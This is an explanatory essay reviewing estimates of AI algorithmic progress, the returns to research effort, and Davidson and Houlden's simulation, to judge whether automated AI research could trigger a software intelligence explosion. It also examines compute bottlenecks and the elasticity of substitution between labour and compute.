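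| Size of each gain compared with the one before | Total improvement, continued forever |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | 1.2-fold |
| 90 percent | 2.7-fold |
| 95 percent | 7-fold |
| 99 percent | about 17,000-fold |
| 100 percent | no limit |

Returns diminish in each of the first four rows, as Thorstad expects. If gains shrink by 5 percent per round, the process levels off at seven times the starting level. If they shrink by 1 percent, it grows enough that almost anyone would call it an explosion, provided the rounds are short. The historical record of science is much too coarse to distinguish between these two rates.

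Yudkowsky illustrates the importance of short rounds with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because a small share of the neutrons emerged after a delay. Without the delay, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second, even if each neutron still led to only 1.0006 new ones.

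Fermi understood how neutrons behave well enough to work out beforehand that the pile would become self-sustaining between its 56th and 57th layers of uranium. Nobody understands AI research that well, and Genewein and colleagues call the dynamics of recursive self-improvement poorly understood. But researchers can measure how fast AI algorithms have improved and compare that with the effort it took.

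## How fast AI algorithms improve and where the gains come from

Researchers measure progress in AI software by how much computation it takes to reach a fixed result. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of that amount, so a method that reaches the same result with half the computation doubles efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. Its loss, a score for how badly a model predicts text, gives later developers a fixed target. By 2026 they could reach it about 700 times faster. Speed therefore rose by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and the time needed halved every nine months. If speed had doubled every two years, as transistor counts do, the gain would have been only 11-fold.

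The figure is limited because GPT-2 is tiny by current standards and its loss reflects only pre-training, the text-prediction stage. Cunningham and colleagues also use training time as a stand-in for computation, but better code can shorten training by keeping the chips busier, without reducing the number of calculations. Estimates for more capable models are much less certain.

### Estimates of the yearly gain

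For a while, the usual figure came from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, who analysed hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance fell about threefold a year, or 22,000-fold over the whole period.

In December 2025 Ho and colleagues published a higher estimate of algorithmic progress, about sixfold a year, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. A single test can't compare models from different years for long, because newer models soon get nearly everything right. Their method, described in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, combines many tests and scores each model's ability and each test's difficulty on the same scale, so two models can be compared even if they never took the same test. The research group Epoch AI uses this method for its capabilities index.

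Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects these estimates along with two others from 2025, one by Scher and one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker.

| Study | Yearly fall in training computation | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main method | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
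| Ho and colleagues, 2025, direct comparison of models | 10-fold | 2 to 400 |
| Scher, 2025 | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |

In the Epoch AI article, a researcher who worked on both Ho studies guesses that the rate of improvement is 10-fold a year when later stages of training are included, with an 80 percent chance that it is between 2-fold and 50-fold.

The ranges are so wide partly because companies rarely publish how much computation they use. Direct comparisons can be very misleading with so little data. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the computation. Extrapolating from that pair would imply a fivefold gain every month, or a 244-million-fold gain in a year. The statistical models can also mislead, because they tend to assume that all companies have equally good methods at any given time. Whitfill has argued that this assumption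 could have made one published estimate as much as nine times the true rate.

The studies also measure different things. Gains on a fixed test look moderate. The small model gpt-oss-20b took about as much computation to train as GPT-3 but scored much higher on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, which implies a gain of two- to fivefold a year. An index of general capability also captures some of the gains from later training. But developers can train models specifically for the tests, which makes progress look faster than it is.

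The computation needed to train a model and the computation needed to run it don't always fall together. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, focuses on running models, because the computation this takes determines how many automated researchers a fixed stock of chips can support. Reasoning models, for example, work through a problem at length before answering. By one estimate, their introduction was worth a tenfold increase in pre-training computation, but they use considerably more computation per answer. They can therefore count as a large gain in training efficiency but a loss in running efficiency.

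### How much of the gain comes from data

Most of these estimates count everything except computation, including better training data, as algorithmic progress. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge calls that label misleading. Developers used to train on largely unsorted web pages, but they now filter the text heavily and add material written by other models.

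Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared improvements in model design between GPT-2 and the 2024 model OLMo 2 with improvements in public training data. The old data consisted of web pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted, about nine billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The newer collections draw on the whole web, and some use a trained classifier to select the most useful text. Better data accounted for most of the progress, although Patel and Han call it naive to conclude that the work on models mattered much less.

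Some data gains also look larger than they are because they leave out earlier computation. DistilBERT, a small model that learned from the outputs of a larger one, kept 97 percent of the larger model's abilities with 3 percent of the training computation. That is a gain of more than thirtyfold, but only if the computation used to train the larger model isn't counted. A company can use this method to reproduce existing abilities with less computation, but it needs other methods to reach new ones.

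### Gains that grow with scale

If algorithmic efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. The two designs differ too little to make that easy to believe. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain estimated earlier.

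The researchers started with a small transformer and changed one component at a time, such as the way it keeps track of word order or the procedure that adjusts its weights. For each version, they measured the computation needed to reach the same score. Most changes made less than a twofold difference, and their benefits overlapped. They also compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, the usual type of language network before transformers. If the separate gains multiplied together, the transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient, but it was actually 7.9 times as efficient.

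Then they trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes, and the gap widened as the models grew. To match a weak transformer, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation. To match a better one, it needed 29 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to the amount of computation typical of notable models in 2023:

- Switching from LSTMs to an early transformer was worth a factor of 352.
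- A better balance between model size and training data was worth 3.7. Developers had been following advice from 2020 to put most of their extra computation into larger models, until a study in 2022 showed that the amount of data should grow equally fast.
- All the other changes they included were worth 2.6 together.

The total gain is about 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, the first two changes account for 88 percent of it. Both improve efficiency more at larger scale. The computation used for notable models grew about fourfold a year, so the transformer's advantage kept growing long after its invention. In a study that only tracks efficiency over time, that growth would look like a series of new discoveries.

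The measured rate of progress depends just as much on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger models with a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only part of the network for each token. The models' efficiency rises 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs but doesn't rise relative to ordinary transformers, because they are twice as efficient as ordinary transformers at every size.

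These results are extrapolated a long way from experiments on models with at most 29 million weights, and the total is sensitive to the exact slope of the LSTM curve. The experiments also did not test improvements in data or anything invented after 2023. The GPT-2 case suggests that progress at small scale was faster than the experiments imply. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the switch from LSTMs cannot explain any of the 700-fold gain, and the minor changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested together account for less than a tenfold gain. Better data and faster code probably explain much of the rest.

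### If hardware stops growing

During a software intelligence explosion, the transformer would keep its current advantage. Without more chips, though, that advantage would stop growing, and further gains would have to come from new discoveries or better data. Gundlach and colleagues add that the most valuable discoveries might be hard to recognise, because a method that works very well at large scale can look useless or even harmful in a small test.

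Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that this makes an explosion less likely but thinks the effect is small. It depends on how companies measure their progress, which he illustrates with invented numbers:

1. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026.
2. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the newer model, so efficiency seems to have risen a little over threefold.
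3. That overstates the gain available with fixed hardware, because the new methods had the benefit of a larger training run.
4. The company should therefore test its 2026 methods with only 10²⁵ operations. If the result matches what the 2025 methods achieve with 2.5 × 10²⁵, the gain is 2.5-fold.

Davidson is right that comparing one year's methods with the previous year's leaves much less room for this error than comparing them with a network from 2012. But only the companies can run the test in the fourth step, and he asks them to publish the results. The Epoch AI article takes the problem more seriously and lowers its estimate of the chance of a software intelligence explosion. It still considers one possible, partly because better data may not depend on scale in the same way. Collecting data also takes time, and Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026)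 concludes that this would slow an explosion but not stop it.

### Kaplan's statement

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who has access to figures that outsiders lack, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. For comparison, Our World in Data reports an estimate of about 9.4 × 10²⁶ for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's strongest models may be exceptions that used more, as the commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

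Kaplan's claim fits the higher estimates of efficiency growth better than the lower ones. Training computation for notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. On a logarithmic scale, efficiency contributes 43 percent of the combined growth if it grows threefold a year and 61 percent if it grows tenfold. *My picture of the present in AI* puts the share at perhaps 60 to 80 percent, which is also a guess.

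Some of Kaplan's evidence concerns reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn from rewards. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his post, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had almost the same pre-training loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's o3 had a worse loss than GPT-4.5 but scored 149, compared with 137 for GPT-4.5. Gundlach and colleagues studied only pre-training up to 2023, so their results and Kaplan's can both be true. But reinforcement learning also takes computation, so some of these gains may come from more computation rather than better methods.

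Computing power also grew while the algorithms improved. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and was spending at a rate of almost $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. Much of a company's computing power goes to experiments rather than final training runs, and Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. His earlier statement is good evidence that capabilities can rise quickly without much larger training runs, but weaker evidence that they would keep rising at the same rate if a company stopped adding chips.

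### Whether AI research is a different kind of science

AI researchers have advantages that most scientists lack. Their experiments run on computers, so they don't have to wait for a crop to grow or a factory to open. They can repeat a test exactly, score it automatically and send a successful change to every colleague as a file. If slow physical experiments and slow communication are the main limits on other sciences, AI research should move faster.

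These advantages are greatest for small improvements. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking an answer takes little time or computing power, as in making a finished model run faster, and less with new model designs. Testing a faster program takes minutes, but testing a new design may need a large training run. The scores are also harder to interpret than they look. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size, so a ten-point gain at one level may not mean the same as a ten-point gain at another.

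Large advances have come at irregular intervals. The transformer accounts for most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could explain, and years of small refinements followed it. Reasoning models brought another jump. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* breaks this down by company and finds that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and Anthropic's only in late 2025, with fairly steady progress before and after each jump. nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer, suspects that both companies benefited from the same method at different times. If so, Anthropic's jump is poor evidence for the conclusion some people drew, that AI had begun to speed up its own development.

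Fast tests could make progress more uneven. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves one part of a system until another part limits the whole. Suppose two processes each take half of a system's computation, and AI reduces the computation needed for one of them 100-fold. Total efficiency then rises only 1.98-fold, and even eliminating that process's computation would only double it.

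Easy discoveries run out in AI, as they do elsewhere. Tadepalli's examples are removing duplicate text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of data. Both brought substantial gains, but each could be discovered only once. Efficiency has kept rising by several times a year, but companies have also been putting far more people and computing power into finding improvements.

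## Returns to research effort and the threshold for acceleration

A sixfold yearly gain in efficiency could lead to an intelligence explosion or a slowdown, depending on how much research effort it took. The key ratio is r, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Most estimates of r for AI use the same model.

### The Jones model

The economist Charles Jones, who later worked with Bloom, published the model in 1995 to explain the growth of whole economies. Chan and colleagues apply it to AI. They write A for the quality of AI software and E for effective research effort, and assume that

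dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ

where dA/dt is the speed at which software improves. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, which is easier to interpret:

growth rate = A^(−β) E^λ

The exponent β measures the fishing-out effect. If β is 1, a team of fixed size achieves half the growth rate once software is twice as good, and a quarter once it is four times as good. The exponent λ measures the stepping-on-toes effect. Doubling the team doubles the growth rate if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41 percent if λ is 0.5.

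While people do the research, effort grows only as fast as companies hire. Software's growth rate stays constant if the rise in E^λ cancels the rise in A^β, which happens when software doubles r = λ/β times for every doubling of effort. A field can therefore progress steadily even with a very low r, as long as it adds researchers fast enough.

Full automation links effort to the software itself, and a threshold appears:

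1. On fixed hardware, software that runs twice as efficiently supports twice as many automated researchers. Effort is therefore proportional to software quality, or E = kA, where k is a constant.
2. Putting kA in place of E makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β).
3. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as software improves, and progress accelerates. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls.
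4. Since r is λ/β, progress accelerates only if r is above 1. If r is exactly 1, growth stays exponential.

Research effort grows in exact proportion to software only when the software gains are in running efficiency. Other improvements make AI systems more capable instead of more numerous. For these, Chan and colleagues have to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency, an assumption they call potentially questionable.

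Eth and Davidson illustrate the threshold in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and after two papers the same hardware can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. If the number of papers needed instead rises by only half each time, from 2 to 3 to 4.5, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and about 1.1 months, and in the model the number of researchers becomes infinite after eight months. Progress speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before, and slows down if it takes more.

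### Why r alone does not fix the pace

Chan and colleagues work through an example with average values from three fields of AI research, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the pace implied by Ho and colleagues' estimate of a sixfold gain per year. Progress becomes ten times faster after eight and a half doublings, which take about 17 months.

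The table compares this example with two variations on the same formula. One halves λ and leaves β alone, and the other halves both.

| λ | β | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for nine doublings | Time until progress is ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 76% | 17 months | 17 months |
| 0.70 | 1.01 | 0.69 | 124% | about 9 years | never |
| 0.70 | 0.505 | 1.39 | 87% | 25 months | 32 months |

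Halving λ makes progress slow down instead of accelerate, so software takes nine years rather than a year and a half to improve about 500-fold. Halving both exponents leaves r unchanged, but the tenfold speed-up takes nearly twice as long. This is because r shows only whether λ is larger than β, while the pace depends on the difference between them.

With both exponents halved, software also has to become about 130,000 times better before progress is ten times faster, compared with about 370 times better in the original example. If there is a limit to how good software can get, the slower process might reach it before progress has sped up that much.

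Chan and colleagues' value for λ, 1.40, is suspiciously high. It means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of progress by 2.6. Economists usually take 1 as the maximum, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of one another's work. If we lower λ to 1 and keep the same r, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months.

The example is cautious in starting at the current pace of progress, with no initial jump, but it is much less cautious about how the process ends. In the first row of the table, the model reaches infinity at 19 months, less than two months after the tenfold speed-up. Chan and colleagues say that real constraints rule this out, because some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware speed is limited.

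### How researchers estimate r

If effort and results have both grown steadily for a long time, r is the growth rate of results divided by the growth rate of effort. Between 1948 and 2014, US productivity grew by 1.41 percent a year and research effort by 5.15 percent, which gives an r of 0.27. Bloom and colleagues got 0.32 with a slightly different method. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, fitted a fuller statistical model to the same data and got 0.25. For chips, r is much higher. Bloom and colleagues' figures imply an r of about 5, and Eth and Davidson cite an estimate of about 7 for computing hardware over a longer history.

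Steady growth makes r easy to calculate but doesn't reveal λ and β separately. A field with λ = 0.5 and β = 2 would have the same steady history as one with λ = 1 and β = 4. In the US data, effort and productivity rose so closely together that 67 years of figures contain about as much information on the separate exponents as three independent years would. Erdil and colleagues could not rule out that λ was zero, in which case the measured research effort would have had no effect on productivity. Few people would believe that, but it shows how much the estimate of r depends on assuming that research drives growth.

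#### The chess engine

Separating the exponents requires a case where effort rises and falls in ways that progress doesn't simply mirror. Erdil and colleagues found one in Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They measured output by converting each gain in its chess rating into the extra computing time that would have produced the same gain. They measured effort by the number of tests of proposed changes the project completed each day. This gave them 255 measurements of output between 2013 and 2024, while most fields offer one or two.

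Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and testing by 23 percent, so dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4. The full model gives 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The estimates differ because division assumes that effort and results have already settled into steady growth together, which takes a long time when λ is low. For Stockfish, λ was only 0.39. Researchers who have only average growth rates could be making the same threefold error without knowing it.

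An r of 0.83 would mean that progress slows after automation, but it is only a little more than one standard error below the threshold. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives this estimate the most weight because it has the best data, and treats it as weak evidence against an explosion. However, chess may be a poor guide to AI research, and the number of tests is an imperfect measure of research labour because it also reflects how much computing power volunteers and developers had.

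#### Estimates for other kinds of software

For other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress over several years. They counted the authors who had published on each subject and estimated r using Bayesian inference, which starts with a range of possible values and narrows it to fit the data. Their starting range was wide, from 0.03 to 37. The table gives the results.

| Software | Time for efficiency to double | Central estimate of r | 90 percent interval |
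|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Solvers for logic problems such as 3-SAT | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under fixed constraints) | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

All the central estimates are above 1, but three of the four intervals include values below 1. The highest estimate, for logic solvers, has some of the weakest support. Erdil and colleagues derived the solvers' two-year doubling time from the two-year doubling time of Moore's law and a study's claim that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware.

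The separate exponents are even less certain. For computer vision, the interval for λ runs from 0.3 to 6.0. Chan and colleagues' λ of 1.40 comes from later work that used the same method, so the data hardly constrain the pace in their example.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill published that later work through Epoch AI in November 2025. They updated the estimates for computer vision and reinforcement learning and added language models, which matter most for forecasts. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, with language models the highest. The 90 percent intervals are 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. Only the interval for language models lies entirely above the threshold, by a small margin. Ho and Whitfill describe values of λ above 1 as unrealistic, but they hope the ratio of the exponents is more reliable than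 either exponent alone.

### Problems with the data

The intervals don't account for errors in the measures of effort and progress. Author counts are a crude measure of effort because someone who publishes one minor paper counts as much as the leader of a major project, and a company's engineers may not publish at all. The counts also depend on how a field is defined. For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues counted authors of papers that a database had tagged with both "computer vision" and "deep learning". Deep learning was a small subject in 2012, so this count started low and rose steeply. With a broader definition, measured effort would have grown more slowly, and r would have been higher.

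Ideas also spill over from one field to another. Language models use residual connections, which let information skip some of a network's layers and owe a lot to computer vision research. A count of language researchers misses the people who developed them. Including effort from neighbouring fields would raise r if that effort grew more slowly than effort in the field itself, and lower r if it grew faster. Ho and Whitfill lean towards the first possibility for language models, because research staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly at universities than at AI companies.

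Rapid progress may also attract research effort as well as result from it, because researchers tend to move into fields that look promising. Erdil and colleagues looked for a way to separate the two effects in the chess data and did not find one. They say the resulting error could make the results look more or less sensitive to effort than they are.

The most serious problem is that hardware improved throughout the period. Researchers ran more and larger experiments every year, so part of the progress credited to the researchers must have come from the extra computing power. Some discoveries, such as the transformer, were also much more useful at large scale. Both effects make r look higher than it would be on fixed hardware, so Epoch AI concluded in 2024 that the data did not strongly support an explosion driven by software alone, even though most of its estimates of r were above 1.

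The model fits running efficiency best, but the estimates for computer vision and language models measure training efficiency. Chan and colleagues say nobody knows whether the returns are similar for both.

Economists have tested the model on growth of a few percent a year. An intelligence explosion would bring far faster growth, so even perfect data would leave some doubt about whether the model still applies.

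### Estimates for fixed hardware

Ho and Whitfill also tried to correct for the growth in hardware. Instead of counting papers, they estimated the people and computing power that OpenAI put into research between 2022 and 2025. Converted into yearly multiples, their figures are:

- Spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year.
- Staff numbers grew about 2.3-fold a year.
- Computing power accounted for roughly two thirds of the research budget, and people for the other third.
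- Training efficiency improved about threefold a year.

Weighting researchers and computing power by their shares of the budget gives a combined research input that grew about 3.2-fold a year, slightly faster than efficiency. That puts r at about 0.96, but this is the return from increasing both inputs together. If only the number of researchers grows, as it would in a software intelligence explosion, the return falls to the researchers' share of it, about a third, which makes the effective r roughly 0.3. Ho and Whitfill apply the same adjustment to the estimates based on papers, and all of those fall below 1 as well.

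The threefold gain in efficiency may be too low, since later estimates were higher. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, r would be 2.0 before the cut but only about 0.67 after it. Efficiency would have had to grow more than thirtyfold a year for r to stay above 1 after the cut.

The size of the cut is much less certain than the arithmetic suggests. Ho and Whitfill based the budget shares partly on OpenAI's 2024 spending of $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research computing, and they had to guess how much of its other spending to include. They also assumed that extra labour can partly make up for missing experimental compute, and that the budget shares show how much. The cut is too large if labour can replace compute more easily than they assumed, and too small if it can do so less easily.

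Eth and Davidson made a smaller correction in their report for Forethought. They started from the estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and a much rougher estimate of 4 for algorithms in general, calculated by dividing a 28 percent yearly improvement by 7 percent yearly growth in the number of programmers. After adjusting upward for improvements that these figures omit, they judged r to be between 1 and 4. For constant hardware, they lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2. They reasoned that better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so researchers could run more experiments every year on the same hardware.

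An r below 1 would slow progress gradually. Eth and Davidson consider a case in which r is 0.7 and software is doubling every month when automation is complete. Each doubling then takes 35 percent longer than the last, but software still improves about thirtyfold in the first ten months.

### Reasons r could be higher

The usual estimates leave out most of the improvements developers make after the main stage of training, such as fine-tuning a model or giving it better tools. According to Eth and Davidson, one such improvement is often worth more than a fivefold increase in training computation, at least for particular tasks. These gains multiply with those from better training methods, so they could raise r substantially.

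Better training can also make researchers more capable, as well as more numerous. A company that doubles its training efficiency can use the gain to train a more capable model, and one more capable researcher may contribute more than two ordinary ones. Chan and colleagues add that even a very large number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius. If this is right, effort grows faster than A, and progress could accelerate even if r is somewhat below 1 on the usual measure.

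Davidson and Houlden try to quantify these considerations in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They start from the estimate for computer vision and adjust it five times.

| Adjustment | Resulting r |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes researchers more capable | 2.8 |
| Developers improve models after the main stage of training | 4 |
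| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer find methods that work only on larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Easy improvements run out before full automation | 1.2 |

The adjustments are large compared with the distance from the threshold, and most of them are guesses. The first doubles r, and without it the final estimate would be 0.6. Davidson and Houlden based the doubling on small machine-learning experiments, which suggested a factor of 1.7, and on studies of human productivity, which suggested 2.5. In an appendix, they leave out gains in capability and still get an r between 1 and 2, but they do not deduct for fixed hardware or for the easy improvements running out, which would reduce it to between 0.3 and 0.6. Their case for acceleration therefore depends heavily on better training producing better researchers, which nobody has measured well.

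### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

An estimate of r shows only whether progress would speed up at first. To estimate how much progress would follow, Davidson and Houlden simulated an AI company that has automated all its research. They define full automation as replacing every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which gives 900 times as much research labour. Hardware stays fixed throughout. The results depend mainly on three quantities.

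#### The initial speed-up

The initial speed-up is how many times faster software improves, compared with 2020 to 2024, as soon as the automated researchers start work. Davidson and Houlden, who call the rate of improvement "software progress", set the speed-up between 2 and 32, with a median of 8.

With 900 times the labour, the speed-up is only eightfold because the company has no extra computing power for experiments. In a survey, five AI researchers expected overall AI progress to become 2 to 20 times faster, with an average of 5, which corresponds to a tenfold speed-up in software. When they estimated each source of improvement separately, their answers implied a speed-up of 28. A simple calculation gives 15, because running 30 times as many researchers multiplies progress by 2.8 and making each one think 30 times as fast multiplies it by another 5.5. Extra speed helps more than extra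 researchers because a faster researcher does not duplicate anyone else's work.

Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median partly because weaker AI systems would already have sped up research by then and taken some of the easiest gains.

#### The returns and the ceiling

Davidson and Houlden use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r, with a median of 1.2. This gives about a 60 percent chance that progress accelerates after the initial jump. That figure follows from the width of the range they chose, so it is no more reliable than their median.

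The third quantity is the distance to the ceiling, beyond which software cannot improve on the same hardware. They estimate that a person's learning up to adulthood takes the equivalent of about 10²⁴ calculations, and they assume that the first fully automated researcher will take about 10²⁸ to train. Matching the efficiency of human learning would therefore be an improvement of about four factors of ten, with a range of two to six. They estimate that software could then improve by another four to ten factors of ten because, for example, a brain receives little training data for its size and people spend most of their time learning things unrelated to AI research. The total is 6 to 16 factors of ten, or 6 to 16 years of AI progress at recent rates.

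Davidson and Houlden admit the second stage involves a lot of guesswork. The gains would also be far larger than any in the historical record. The fastest gain they cite is a hundredfold improvement over three years in the efficiency of training GPT-2.

In the simulation, r falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero at the ceiling. When r starts close to 1, this decline soon ends any acceleration. With the median values, r drops below 1 after software has covered a sixth of the distance to the ceiling, or a little under two orders of magnitude. Progress then begins to slow, although it remains much faster than it is now. Acceleration would last far longer if returns did not fall until software was close to the ceiling.

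A fourth, less important quantity determines how quickly progress speeds up or slows down. It is λ multiplied by the share of research that depends on labour instead of computing power, and its median is 0.3. With this value and an r of 1.2, each doubling at the start takes 97 percent as long as the one before. The acceleration is so gentle that most of the extra progress in the median case comes from the initial jump.

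#### The results

Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times with values drawn at random from these ranges and counted how often several years' worth of overall AI progress occurred in a short period.

| Amount of progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

Davidson and Houlden conclude that AI progress, averaged over a year, could easily be more than three times as fast as it has been and might be more than ten times as fast. At three times the past pace, one year would bring about as much progress as the roughly three years between GPT-2 and the first version of ChatGPT. Davidson and Houlden do not expect progress to be 30 times as fast unless researchers discover a fundamentally different approach to AI.

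The results for a full year depend more on the assumed initial speed-up than on the feedback loop. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software, so three years of overall progress in one year requires six years of software progress, which a constant sixfold speed-up would provide. In the range they chose for the initial speed-up, the chance that it exceeds six is about 60 percent, and the chance that it exceeds 20, which would produce ten years of overall progress, is about 17 percent. Over a year, then, the cases in which progress accelerates and the cases in which it slows down seem to cancel out almost exactly.

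Acceleration makes more difference over four months. At a constant pace, three years of progress in that time would need an 18-fold speed-up, which has about a 20 percent chance. In the simulation, the chance of three years of progress is 40 percent. Ten years of progress in four months would need a 60-fold speed-up, which is outside the assumed range, so the simulation's 10 percent chance of that outcome comes entirely from acceleration. An explosion that compressed years of progress into months would therefore probably need an r well above 1, or an initial jump near the top of the range.

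Davidson and Houlden tested two other versions of their model. In one, a company has to retrain its models from scratch and uses some of its efficiency gains to shorten the training, which hardly changes the results. In the other, AI speeds up research gradually over five years before automation is complete. The chance of ten years of progress in one year then rises to about 30 percent, but this version also starts with a higher r and a more distant ceiling, because it begins when software is less advanced.

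They describe their calculation as back-of-the-envelope and put little faith in the exact numbers. Some of its assumptions are pessimistic, such as that hardware stops growing as soon as research is automated. Others may be too optimistic. For example, the model sets the elasticity of substitution between labour and experimental compute at 1, which means that adding researchers always increases output, even with the same computers. If the true value is lower, a workforce 900 times as large could spend much of its time waiting for experiments.

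## Whether computing power or human tasks would hold automated research back

Extra researchers may add little without extra computers, because AI researchers test their ideas by training models, and a software intelligence explosion adds no chips. Extra researchers may also add little if AI can do most research tasks but a few still require people. A shortage of computing power or people could hold back the feedback loop even if r, measured with all inputs growing, were well above 1.

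### The elasticity of substitution

Economists describe how easily one input replaces another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, or σ. Suppose that research combines labour L with experimental compute K, the computing power that researchers need to test ideas, and that the two count equally at the start. The usual formula for the combined research input F is

F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

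A company starts with one unit of labour and one unit of compute, so F is 1. It then automates its researchers and has 100 units of labour, but still only one unit of compute.

- If σ is 2, then ρ is 0.5. Labour contributes ½ × √100, or 5, and compute contributes ½. The formula squares the total of 5.5, which gives about 30.
- If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1. Labour contributes ½ × 1/100, or 0.005, and compute still contributes ½. The formula takes the inverse of 0.505, which gives 1.98.

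So the hundredfold workforce does 30 times as much research if σ is 2, and just under twice as much if σ is 0.5. The table gives the results for other values of σ, also with compute fixed at one unit.

| σ | 100 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 266 | no limit |
| 1 | 10 | 32 | no limit |
| 0.83 | 6 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what σ means for an explosion driven by software alone. They start from the Jones model, in which λ measures the stepping-on-toes effect and β the fishing-out effect, and suppose that AI can fully replace human researchers. Growth then runs away under different conditions:

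- If σ is above 1, λ must be larger than β, which is the familiar requirement that r exceed 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, λ multiplied by labour's share of research must be larger than β. Ho and Whitfill used this rule when they cut their estimates of r to about a third.
- If σ is below 1, β must be negative, which means that ideas get easier to find as software improves.

Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β implausible, because a fixed team of human researchers could then produce an explosion without AI. But their conditions describe growth that never stops accelerating. With σ at 0.83, research could still become many times faster before it got near the ceiling, and years of progress might take only months.

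### Evidence from AI companies' budgets

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how four companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) divided their research between staff and computing power from 2014 to 2024, as computing power became far cheaper relative to salaries. A company minimizing its research costs will respond by using more compute per employee, and σ determines how much more. If compute halves in price relative to wages, compute per employee should rise by a factor of 2^σ. It would rise sixfold if σ were 2.58 and would not change if σ were zero.

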